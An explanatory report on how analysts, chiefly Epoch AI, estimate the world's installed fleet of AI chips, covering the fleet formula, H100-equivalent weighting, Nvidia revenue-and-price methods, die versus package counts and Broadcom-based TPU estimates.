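# Measuring the World's Installed Fleet of AI Chips

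## What an estimate of the AI chip fleet counts

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI models. The main examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Data centres link thousands of these chips to train new models and run finished ones for users. The installed fleet is all such chips in service on a given date. Its size limits how much AI the world can train and use at once, but nobody publishes a full count.

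Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reported $102.3 billion in revenue from its AI computing business for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, but its accounts do not give the number of chips sold. Google does not disclose TPU volumes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimates chip volumes in its *AI Chip Sales* database using earnings reports, analysts' price figures and press coverage. For most of its estimates, the high end of the range is about twice the low end.

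Direct unit figures occasionally appear, but even these need interpreting. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell chips outside China through October. Hopper and Blackwell are chip generations, or families of chips that share a design. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Huang counted the two pieces of silicon inside each Blackwell package as separate GPUs. The usual method counts each package as one chip, which reduces the Blackwell figure to 3 million.

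Even if every maker published exact unit sales, the total would be a poor measure of the fleet, because chips differ so much in speed. The standard unit of speed is FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), the number of additions and multiplications a chip can do each second. The figure quoted is normally the maker's rated peak, which depends on the number format, or how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Common formats today use 16, 8 or 4 bits, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed.

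To make the ratings easier to read, analysts divide them by the rating of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and express the result in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI uses 8-bit ratings, which put Google's TPU v7 at about 2.3 H100e and its old TPU v4i, at the bottom of the scale, at 0.07. A Blackwell chip in one of Nvidia's GB200 systems has about 36 times the TPU v4i's rating. Other formats can change these ratios somewhat.

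The number of chips sold can be a poor guide to the computing capacity they add. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 362,000 H20s in the first quarter of 2025. The H20 is a Hopper variant that Nvidia cut down for China to satisfy US export rules. Nvidia sold fewer of the full-strength H100s and H200s, about 329,000. The H20s added some 54,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) to the world's capacity, while the H100s and H200s added 329,000, about six times as much.

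### The fleet formula

Nearly every published estimate of the fleet, whatever its authors call it, is a version of one sum:

**fleet capacity at time t = the sum, over all chip types, of (units sold so far × share still running × weight per chip)**

The first term is total sales up to date t. The second removes chips that are not working at that date, because their owners have retired them or have not yet switched them on. The third converts each chip into whatever the analyst wants to measure. If every weight is 1, the sum is a plain chip count. If the weight is H100e, the sum is arithmetic capacity. The weight can also be tokens per second, where a token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes.

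Every dispute about the size of the fleet is about one of these terms. This includes disputes about coverage, since leaving out a chip type has the same effect as setting its sales to zero. Epoch AI deliberately leaves out Nvidia's L40, a lesser data-centre chip whose sales it cannot determine precisely, as well as gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars. Its records start in 2022 for Nvidia and later for most other makers.

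A hypothetical fleet shows how the terms interact. It contains 100 A100s (Nvidia's flagship before Hopper), 100 H100s and 100 Blackwell chips in GB200 systems, all running. The example uses H100e weights calculated from Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | Number | Share of chips | H100e each | Total H100e | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 100 | 33% | 0.32 | 32 | 8% |
| H100 | 100 | 33% | 1 | 100 | 26% |
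| GB200 | 100 | 33% | 2.53 | 253 | 66% |
| Fleet | 300 | 100% | | 385 | 100% |

The GB200s are a third of the chips but about two thirds of the capacity, so errors in counting the newest chips affect the estimate far more than errors in counting old ones. Missing 15% of the GB200s would lower the estimate by 38 H100e, which is more than all the A100s contribute together. An error of that size is realistic, since the revenue model in Epoch AI's methodology yields 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, about 15% below Huang's 3 million.

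The share of capacity still running also depends on which chips are out of use. Scrapping every A100 would reduce the fleet's capacity by 8%, while leaving half the GB200s uninstalled would reduce it by a third.

Weighting chips differently can change an estimate of the fleet even when the chips counted are the same. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a finding from November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models on long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures use the same chip sales data. They differ because a chip's memory and its links to other chips affect how fast it can serve a model, and a FLOP/s rating measures neither.

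### Stock and flow

The fleet is a stock, the quantity that exists on a given date, while sales are a flow, the quantity that arrives during a period. People quote growth rates for both, often in the same units, but the two rates can differ.

Suppose the toy fleet's owner bought the A100s in the first year, the H100s in the second and the GB200s in the third. The flow of chips stays at 100 a year, but the flow of capacity rises from 32 to 100 to 253 H100e, growing about 3.1-fold and then 2.5-fold. The stock of capacity rises from 32 to 132 to 385 H100e, growing 4.1-fold and then 2.9-fold. For year three, "AI compute grew 2.9-fold", "AI compute grew 2.5-fold" and "chip sales did not grow" would all be defensible summaries of the same purchases.

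Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), tripled in 2025, and that additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. The year's additions were therefore twice the opening stock, so about two thirds of the capacity at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. The stock can also keep growing when additions fall. If additions had halved the following year, the stock would still have grown by a third.

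Published series do not always clearly label whether they measure stock or flow. Epoch AI reported in an earlier analysis that "total available computing capacity" has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That wording suggests a stock, but the trend line is fitted to quarterly sales, which are a flow. Epoch AI's later figure is explicitly a flow measure, with quarterly additions growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly sixfold in 2023. The earlier rate is higher partly because its period includes that surge.

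### Sold, delivered, installed and in use

A chip passes through several stages between the factory and a working data centre, and an estimate can count it at any of them.

A chip counts as sold when its maker books the revenue, which can happen before any data centre receives it, such as when Nvidia sells to a company that assembles servers. It is delivered when it has reached its buyer and is ready for installation. It is installed when it sits in a data centre with power and cooling and can accept work. It is in use when it is running a job. The installed fleet is every chip that has been installed and not retired, including idle ones.

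Epoch AI aims to count chips at delivery, but it lacks the evidence to do so for every maker. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes its AMD figures as chips produced and sold, and its Google figures as chips manufactured by Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs. Its Amazon figures are based largely on the contents of two big data-centre campuses, where chips are at a much later stage. The world total therefore combines chips counted at different stages between manufacture and installation. This hardly affects a count of all chips ever sold, but it can matter a good deal for an estimate of the fleet on a particular day, because so much of the capacity is new.

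The share of sold chips that is running depends on the delay between sale and operation. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to install after delivery, but by late 2025 it said installation took weeks. Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of it was running if the typical delay was one quarter, or 12 million if it was two. The delay can also be much longer than installation takes. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that chips sit in warehouses when the grid cannot supply enough power.

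That overview also puts total shipments at roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. This matches the capacity figure of 20 million H100e only because the average chip sold up to then happened to be about as powerful as one H100. The match makes the two figures easy to confuse, but they will diverge as faster chips take over.

A chip's user may not be its owner. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Those chips also appear in the holdings of the cloud companies, so adding a table of users to a table of owners would count them twice. The OpenAI figure is derived from the electrical capacity of the data centres that OpenAI rents, 1.9 gigawatts, rather than from chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users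 Documentation* allows for a lag between Nvidia's sales and when OpenAI can use the hardware.

### Rated capacity and work done

Everything so far concerns the chips' rated peak speed, which a chip would reach if its arithmetic units were never idle. In real work they are often idle, mostly because data has yet to arrive from memory or from other chips.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how far Nvidia's chips fall short of their rated speeds when serving a language model. Epoch's researchers built a model of the chips' speed from rated specifications, then adjusted it to fit 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, a language model with openly available weights. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. For a cabinet of 72 GB200 chips, these corrections cut the predicted output from 640,000 tokens a second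 to 400,000.

The kind of work matters even more than the efficiency. By the same analysis, the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could together have generated about 20 billion tokens a second when answering 8,000-token prompts, but about 500 million a second with 128,000-token prompts. Useful output differs fortyfold between the two cases, even though the chips and their ratings are the same.

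Even the corrected figures measure the fleet's capacity, and estimating how much it actually produced requires separate evidence. Google has said that it serves 1.2 billion tokens a second, probably counting both input and output tokens. Converting that figure to a number of chips requires knowing how large the models were and how busy the hardware was. For the same reasons, a fleet that doubles in H100e has not necessarily doubled its output.

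### Who needs the number

Forecasters of AI progress use the fleet as an input, since more computing power allows bigger training runs and more experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the hardware chapter of a scenario about advanced AI, projects that the world's stock will grow from 10 million H100e to 100 million by the end of 2027. It multiplies two yearly growth factors, 1.35 for better chips and 1.65 for more chips. In the fleet formula, the first applies to the weights and the second to the units, so a reader who doubts the forecast can specify which factor they dispute.

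Governments mostly want to know each country's share of AI computing power. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and whether the restrictions work depends on how much computing power China has compared with everyone else. Customs data collected by Epoch AI suggest that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a middle value of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total.

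Energy planners need to weight each chip by the watts it draws at full load. The toy fleet's A100s draw up to 400 watts each, its H100s 700 and its GB200s 1,200, for a total of 230 kilowatts. The GB200s account for 52% of that, well below their 66% share of the arithmetic, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Servers, cooling and the building itself roughly double the demand, according to Epoch AI, so the 300 chips would need a connection of about 460 kilowatts. This estimate should include only installed chips, because chips in a warehouse draw no power.

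## Counting Nvidia chips from revenue and prices

Because Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI chips but not the number it sells, Epoch AI divides the revenue by an average price per chip. It has more confidence in its Nvidia figures than in those for any other maker, including Google, whose TPUs it counts by a similar method. For each type of chip in each quarter, the calculation is:

**chips sold = Compute revenue × share from hardware × share from that chip type ÷ average price**

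### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's Data Center revenue covers everything it sells for use in data centres. Until 2026, the company regularly split this into Compute, which includes AI chips, and Networking, which covers cables, switches and other equipment for linking chips. Epoch AI starts its chip count from Compute revenue.

| Nvidia fiscal year | Approximate period | Data Center revenue | Compute revenue |
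|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Feb 2022 to Jan 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 2024 | Feb 2023 to Jan 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| 2025 | Feb 2024 to Jan 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| 2026, first three quarters | Feb to Oct 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

The Compute figures add up to about $264 billion. Nvidia gave no explicit split for fiscal 2023, so Epoch AI estimated that year's figure by assuming that Compute was 75% of the total.

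Nvidia's Compute revenue includes AI software and its cloud rental service, but these brought in only about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024. Epoch AI subtracts between 1% and 5% of Compute revenue to exclude them. The cloud service is unlikely to involve many uncounted chips, since Nvidia mostly runs it on hardware that it has sold to other companies and rents back.

Epoch AI then divides the remaining revenue among chip types. Nvidia gives no consistent breakdown, but its executives' comments to investors show the main shifts in sales from one chip to another. They said, for example, that H100 revenue was much higher than A100 revenue by January 2023, and that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of Compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025. By October 2025, the B300, an upgraded Blackwell with more memory, accounted for two thirds of Blackwell sales. For the cut-down chips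 that Nvidia made for China, Epoch AI relies largely on China's share of sales, which was about 13% in 2024. Where Nvidia gave no figure, Epoch AI estimates the shares itself.

For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the three months to January 26, 2025, the chip's first big quarter. Removing 3% for software and cloud services leaves about $10.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips in GB200 systems sell for $33,000 to $42,000 each, with a middle value of about $37,200. At the middle price, the remaining revenue corresponds to about 287,000 chips.

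The next step is to assign those chips to calendar quarters. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end on the last Sunday of January, April, July and October, according to Our World in Data (2026), so 65 of this quarter's 91 days fell in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia sold chips at a constant rate during each fiscal quarter. That puts about 205,000 of the chips in 2024 and the other 82,000 in January 2025. This rough estimate is within 2% of the full model's figure for the last quarter of 2024, which Epoch AI's database lists as 201,000.

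Blackwell revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, so assuming a constant rate probably puts too many of the 287,000 chips in 2024 and too few in January. Such errors move chips between neighbouring quarters but don't change the running total.

To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, drawing prices and other uncertain inputs at random from assumed ranges. The median result is the estimate, and the central 90% of results give its margin of error. For Blackwell chips in late 2024, the margin runs from 172,000 to 235,000. The top is about 1.4 times the bottom, much narrower than the factor of two typical of the database. But the margin reflects only the uncertainty in the assumed ranges, so if the true average price lies outside its range, the true number of chips may lie outside the margin too.

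### Why price is the weak point

Compute revenue comes from company accounts, and the deduction for software can change the chip count by only a few percent. The average price can change it far more. If an H100 cost $25,000 on average instead of $30,000, the same revenue would represent 20% more chips.

Nvidia rarely publishes prices. Its DGX A100 server, launched in 2020, may have been its last flagship AI product with an official list price. The server cost $199,000 and contained eight A100s, which works out to about $25,000 per chip. In 2023, a single A100 without a server cost around $10,000. Dividing revenue by the lower price instead of the higher one would give an estimate of 2.5 times as many A100s.

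Discounts widen the spread in prices. In a small set of public listings that Epoch AI collected, H100 servers cost about $35,000 per chip. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that in 2025 the largest cloud companies paid $190,000 for a server with eight H100s, or just under $24,000 per chip. Public clouds and the biggest consumer internet companies accounted for about half of Nvidia's Data Center revenue in fiscal 2025, according to Nvidia, so the discounted price is a better guide to the average than the listed price.

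Some of the confusion comes from comparing whole servers with bare chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that the GPUs in an H100 server cost about $24,000 each, while the complete server cost about $34,000 per GPU. When Nvidia sells a complete server, its Compute revenue also includes most of the other parts. When a company such as Dell or Supermicro builds the server, much of the money for those parts goes to other companies. One 2023 estimate put Nvidia's own H100 servers at about 20% of its Data Center revenue, which would mean that parts other than GPUs made up less than 10% of that revenue. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for these sales rather than modeling them separately.

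The number to divide by is therefore Nvidia's Compute revenue per chip, including revenue from whatever else it sold with the chip. This can be higher than the price of the bare chip, and can be lower than the price of a complete system because Nvidia books networking separately.

Networking affects price estimates most for Blackwell chips, which Nvidia sells mainly in NVL72 racks that link 72 chips to work as one machine. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, including the links between chips. Networking made up 18% of Data Center revenue in the quarter that Epoch AI examined, and Epoch AI treats that figure as a rough upper limit on networking's share of a rack's price. Subtracting the full 18% leaves $36,000 to $40,000 per chip.

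Epoch AI also has to count the H100 and H200 together, because Nvidia has never said how many of each it sold. The two chips are rated for similar arithmetic speeds, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, the extra memory adds about $1,000 to the cost of making the chip. Nvidia keeps roughly 75% of its revenue after production costs, so it would need to charge about $4,000 more for an H200 to keep the same margin. If half the H100s and H200s sold in a given quarter were H200s, the average price would rise by about $2,000, and the estimated number of chips would fall by about 7%.

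Estimates of Blackwell prices vary too. Huang said in March 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. HSBC estimated a price of $2.6 million for a GB200 rack, or $36,000 per chip, and $30,000 to $35,000 per chip for the boards inside it. Epoch AI also estimated that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, which would imply a price of $25,000 to $32,000 at Nvidia's usual margins. It gave this approach less weight because it did not know Nvidia's margin on the B200.

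Epoch AI estimated a price of $35,000 to $40,000 per chip from rack prices, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". It then added 10% to 20% for the chips in GB300 systems, mainly because they have more memory. Apple reportedly paid more than this, up to $55,000 per chip for GB300 racks, but it is a much smaller buyer than the big cloud companies and its racks included networking.

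| Chip | Period | Low price | High price | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000 | $35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000 | $32,000 | $28,200 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000 | $30,000 | $25,600 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $12,200 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000 | $13,000 | $11,400 |
| Blackwell in GB200 systems | 2024 to 2025 | $33,000 | $42,000 | $37,200 |
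| Blackwell in GB300 systems | 2025 | $38,000 | $49,000 | $43,200 |

### Two counts from the same Hopper revenue

Hopper is a rare case where prices can be checked, because Huang gave both a revenue total and a chip total. He said the 4 million Hoppers sold outside China brought in $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each.

Epoch AI gets a higher revenue figure, about $126 billion, by multiplying Compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share of sales, again leaving out the versions for China. At $30,000 per chip, that would be 4.2 million chips, close to Huang's count. At Huang's average of $25,000, it would be 5 million, and a chief executive would be unlikely to understate sales by that much.

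The most likely explanation is that the $126 billion includes revenue from sources other than Hopper chips. If server parts made up 10% of it, the top of the range suggested by the 2023 estimate, they would account for about $13 billion. Software and cloud services might account for another $4 billion. Epoch AI also leaves the L40 out of its count, so any revenue from L40 sales is included in the Hopper total. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023.

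Together, these deductions would lower the total to about $107 billion, which Huang could reasonably have rounded to $100 billion. Epoch AI might also have assigned too little revenue to the A100 or Blackwell, although it considers Nvidia's comments on the split fairly specific.

This also explains why Epoch AI's Hopper prices are higher than many reported prices for a bare H100. By late 2024, reported prices were between $20,000 and $25,000, but Epoch AI's range for that year starts at $25,000. Epoch AI raised the range partly to cover server revenue and partly to bring its estimate closer to Huang's chip count.

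### Chips, dies and the "6 million" Blackwells

Huang's chip counts can also be used to test the whole model, but the figure of 6 million Blackwells must first be halved, because it counts dies (separate pieces of silicon) and each package holds two. According to the small print on Huang's slide, Blackwell and Rubin have "2 GPUs per chip". By that count, an NVL72 rack contains 144 GPUs, rather than the 72 in its name.

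Counting dies as packages would greatly inflate an estimate of the fleet. At 2.53 H100e each, 3 million packages amount to 7.6 million H100e, but applying the same weight to their 6 million dies would give 15.2 million. The extra 7.6 million is nearly twice the capacity of all the Hoppers in Huang's count.

Sources' labels are sometimes unreliable about whether they count dies or packages. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) labels its Blackwell count as "GPU dies", but it assigns 72 to an NVL72 rack, which is the number of packages. The safest check is to work out how many GPUs a source assigns to a product whose contents are known.

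### How well the model matches Nvidia's count

With the dies converted to packages, the comparison for sales through October 2025, outside China, looks like this:

| | Huang's figures | Epoch AI's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Total chips | 7.0 million | 6.85 million | −2% |
| Total capacity | 11.6 million H100e | 10.7 million H100e | −7% |

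The total number of chips is almost right, but only because the extra Hoppers partly offset the missing Blackwells. They offset less of the shortfall in H100e, because each Blackwell counts for more than each Hopper.

The Hopper result is also weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug lowered the prices and pushed the number of Hoppers above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total back almost to where it had been. This was a sensible use of the best evidence available, but because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit Huang's Hopper count, that count is not an independent test of the model.

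Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts thought Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion. The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's database add up to about 963,000. Here too, the figures agree partly because Epoch AI used the same report as evidence for its H20 price.

Blackwell is the more informative test, and the model's estimate of 2.54 million packages falls short of the 3 million implied by Huang's figure of 6 million dies. The high ends of Epoch AI's quarterly ranges for Blackwell add up to only 2.97 million packages, so a true count of 3 million would lie just outside the model's margin of error. Rounding does not easily explain the gap. The model's estimate equals about 5.1 million dies, which Huang would have rounded to 5 million. A figure that rounds to 6 million must be at least 5.5 million dies, or 2.75 million packages. Epoch AI adds that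 the head of a public company is more likely to round sales down than up.

One explanation Epoch AI offers is that it assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. This would fit the direction of both errors but cannot account for the whole gap. At the model's average Blackwell price of about $39,000, 3 million chips would have brought in about $118 billion. Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter to January 2025, and Blackwell's 70% share of Compute revenue in the next quarter was worth about $24 billion. Compute revenue in the two quarters after that totaled about $77 billion. Even if all of that had come from Blackwell, its revenue over the four quarters would be only about $112 billion, and Nvidia was still selling Hoppers at the time.

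Nvidia may also have sold a cheaper mix of Blackwells than Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI uses prices for chips in GB200 and GB300 systems, but Nvidia also sells somewhat cheaper B200s and B300s outside those systems, as well as the less powerful B100. If Nvidia sold more of these cheaper chips, the same revenue would represent more chips, though each would add less capacity. The split between GB200 and GB300 systems matters less. Even if every Blackwell had been in a GB200 system, the model's Blackwell revenue of about $100 billion would represent only 2.7 million chips.

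The simplest explanation is that Epoch AI's Blackwell prices are too high. Dividing $100 billion by 3 million chips gives an average price of about $33,000, the bottom of Epoch's range for GB200 systems. HSBC's estimate of $30,000 to $35,000 for a chip on a GB200 board includes that average, and the estimate from production costs is only slightly below it. If Huang's count is accurate, price is probably the largest source of error.

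Nvidia's statement about deliveries also gives no reason to think that the model's Blackwell count is too high. Nvidia said that by April 2025 large cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week, or roughly 70,000 chips. A full quarter at that pace would be about 900,000 chips, more than the 651,000 Blackwells of all kinds that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold between April and June 2025. The comparison is loose because Nvidia gave the pace at one moment and installations can lag behind sales.

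Epoch AI has not tried to resolve the difference fully. It considers the results close enough and has focused on a model that can cover all of Nvidia's AI chips over time. That is a fair judgement for a count of chips sold, but a 15% error in the newest large generation matters more for an estimate of capacity.

### New reporting and the arrival of Rubin

Nvidia made this method harder to use when it began dividing Data Center revenue by type of customer instead of type of product, starting with the quarter that ended in April 2026. One new category covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and the other covers specialised AI clouds, industry and other businesses. These categories help show who is buying the chips, but counting the chips requires the Compute revenue figure.

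Nvidia reported that quarter's revenue under both the old split and the new one. Under the old split, Compute brought in $60.4 billion and Networking $14.8 billion. If all the Compute revenue had come from chips in GB300 systems at $43,200 per chip, Nvidia would have sold about 1.4 million chips in three months, roughly half as many Blackwells as it had sold in total up to October 2025. Nvidia's revenue slides for the following quarter show Data Center revenue only in the new categories.

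Without a figure for Compute revenue, an analyst can estimate it by assuming its share of Data Center revenue, but that share has been changing. It fell from about 87% in the quarter to April 2025 to 80% a year later, while Networking revenue tripled. Nvidia reported Data Center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026. An error of five percentage points in Compute's share would change that quarter's estimate by $5.4 billion, or about 125,000 chips at GB300 prices.

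Nvidia assumed no Compute revenue from China in its forecast for the same quarter. When China was a large market, the estimated number of chips depended on how much revenue came from H20s rather than H100s, because a billion dollars bought more than twice as many H20s. That source of error shrinks if nearly all sales are of full-strength chips.

The quarter also brought the first revenue from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Epoch AI had noted that Nvidia recorded no Rubin sales up to July, although shipments began soon afterwards. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that Vera Rubin, the platform that combines Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's Vera processors, earned $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, nearly twice what Blackwell earned in its first big quarter.

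The number of chips behind that revenue is much less certain. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, points out that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average system price. At a hypothetical $50,000 per chip, $20 billion would represent 400,000 Rubins, but at $70,000, only about 286,000. Either figure would be too high if the revenue includes the networking equipment in the racks. Blackwell-era prices may not help much, since Rubin is a different product and Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028.

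Outside forecasts of Nvidia's product mix offer only limited help with the missing figures. In April 2026, TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026) forecast that Rubin would arrive late and that Blackwell's share of Nvidia's high-end shipments would rise from 61% to 71%. Those are shares of chips, but Epoch AI's method needs shares of revenue. Converting one into the other requires the relative prices of the chip generations, and Rubin's price is uncertain.

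## Counting chips at Google, Amazon, AMD and Chinese makers

Until 2026, Nvidia reported how much it earned from AI computing, which gave analysts a reliable figure to start from. Its rivals publish less. Google and Amazon build chips mostly for their own data centres, AMD's accounts combine its AI chips with its server processors, and Huawei does not disclose how many chips it makes. For these companies, analysts rely on other evidence, such as a supplier's revenue, satellite images of data centres or the supply of memory.

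### Google: from Broadcom's revenue to TPUs

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, a US chip company. Broadcom turns Google's plans into a detailed design and orders production from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending on TPUs from Broadcom's accounts, then divides it by an estimated price per chip to estimate how many Google bought.

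Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year, which ended in early November. This includes some networking chips, but Broadcom's executives have said that custom AI chips bring in about 65% to 70% of the total, or roughly $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The big customers for these custom chips were Google and Meta. Because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, Meta disclosed its spending with Broadcom, which was about $987 million. Subtracting that leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google.

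Google does not publish what it pays per chip, so Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs Broadcom to make and then adds Broadcom's profit. The production cost has four parts: the logic die, which does the arithmetic; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the die in stacks; the advanced packaging that joins the two; and smaller items such as the circuit board. Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is probably around 60%. The price is then:

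**price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)**

A TPU v5p, a training chip, costs about $2,600 to make, so Google would pay $6,500 at a 60% margin. Epoch AI's median price is lower, at $6,000, because the midpoint of its 50% to 65% margin range is slightly below 60%.

| TPU | Production cost | Median price to Google | H100e each | H100e per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950 to $1,400 | $2,700 | 0.20 | 74 |
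| v5p | $2,300 to $2,900 | $6,000 | 0.46 | 77 |
| v6e | $1,600 to $1,900 | $4,100 | 0.93 | 226 |
| v7 | $4,600 to $5,500 | $12,000 | 2.33 | 194 |

The last step is to estimate the mix of TPUs Google bought. In Epoch AI's data for 2024, about 66% were v5es, 24% v5ps and 10% v6es, which gives an average price of about $3,600. At that price, $7.25 billion would buy 2 million TPUs. The database's figure for the calendar year is higher, at 2.19 million, because it includes the last two months of 2024, when Google was buying about twice as much as a year earlier.

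The estimated mix of TPU models is based largely on conversations with industry experts, and errors in it can affect the chip count and the capacity very differently. Google's $7.25 billion would have bought 2.7 million chips if all of it had gone to v5es, or 1.2 million if all of it had gone to v5ps, but the total capacity would be almost the same because the two models offer similar arithmetic per dollar. The v6e offers about three times as much per dollar. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its model to assume that Google moved to new TPUs sooner, and also lowered its margin estimates. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, while its estimate of their capacity rose by 36%.

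An error in the assumed margin affects the estimate for every TPU model. Raising the margin from 50% to 65% increases the estimated price of each TPU by 43% and lowers the estimated count by 30%. In early 2024, Tan said custom chips could earn margins similar to Broadcom's overall margin, then about 75%. In 2025, Broadcom said they earned less than that, and UBS estimated 55%.

### How the price of the v7 changes the count

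Estimates of the TPU v7's price vary more than those for older TPUs. Epoch AI's median estimate of $12,000 matches a report by The Information, and one analyst estimated $13,000. A semiconductor research firm estimated only $8,000, and its figure deserves some weight because its estimates for the v5e, v5p and v6e were all close to Epoch AI's.

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 310,000 v7s in the first quarter of 2026, with a range of 232,000 to 399,000. At $12,000 each, they would have cost Google $3.7 billion. The same money would buy 465,000 chips at $8,000 each, or about 1.1 million H100e of capacity, and 286,000 chips at $13,000 each, or about 670,000 H100e.

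The lower price seems too low given the cost of making the chip. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists 192 gigabytes of memory for the v7. At $15 per gigabyte, the middle of Epoch AI's range for HBM, the memory alone would cost $2,880. To earn a 60% margin at a price of $8,000, Broadcom would have to make the whole chip for $3,200. With Epoch AI's production costs, the margin would be 31% to 43%. In early 2026, Tan firmly rejected a suggestion that margins on custom AI chips had fallen to 45% to 50%, so a price near $12,000 seems more likely.

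Memory prices are now the most important input to a parts-cost model. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% of component spending on the main US companies' AI chips at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. At 63%, a 20% error in the memory price changes the estimated production cost by nearly 13%.

### Broadcom's shipments in 2026

Broadcom's AI revenue reached about $20 billion in fiscal 2025, of which Google probably accounted for $12 billion. This revenue has since grown much faster. Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion for the quarter to early May 2026, with about 40% from networking and the remaining $6.4 billion from custom chips. Epoch AI assumed that Google accounted for 85% of the custom chip revenue, or about $5.5 billion, and from that estimated first-quarter shipments of 441,000 TPUs of all kinds, with a range of 261,000 to 628,000.

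Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that this was about 65% more than in the second quarter and that the new chips added 2 million H100e. Shipments for the first three quarters total about 1.7 million TPUs, and the year's total will be above 2.5 million if fourth-quarter shipments at least match the third quarter's. An expert whose views Third Bridge published expected Google to deploy 2 million to 3 million TPUs in 2026. The shipment figures are consistent with that forecast, though its range is wide and deployment comes after shipment.

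Google's share of Broadcom's revenue is becoming harder to isolate. In 2024, analysts could estimate it by subtracting one large customer whose spending was public. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom is now also increasing shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, and it forecast $21.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue for the quarter to early November, more than in all of fiscal 2025. If 60% of that came from custom chips, each ten percentage points of Google's share of custom-chip revenue would be worth $1.3 billion, or about 108,000 TPU v7s.

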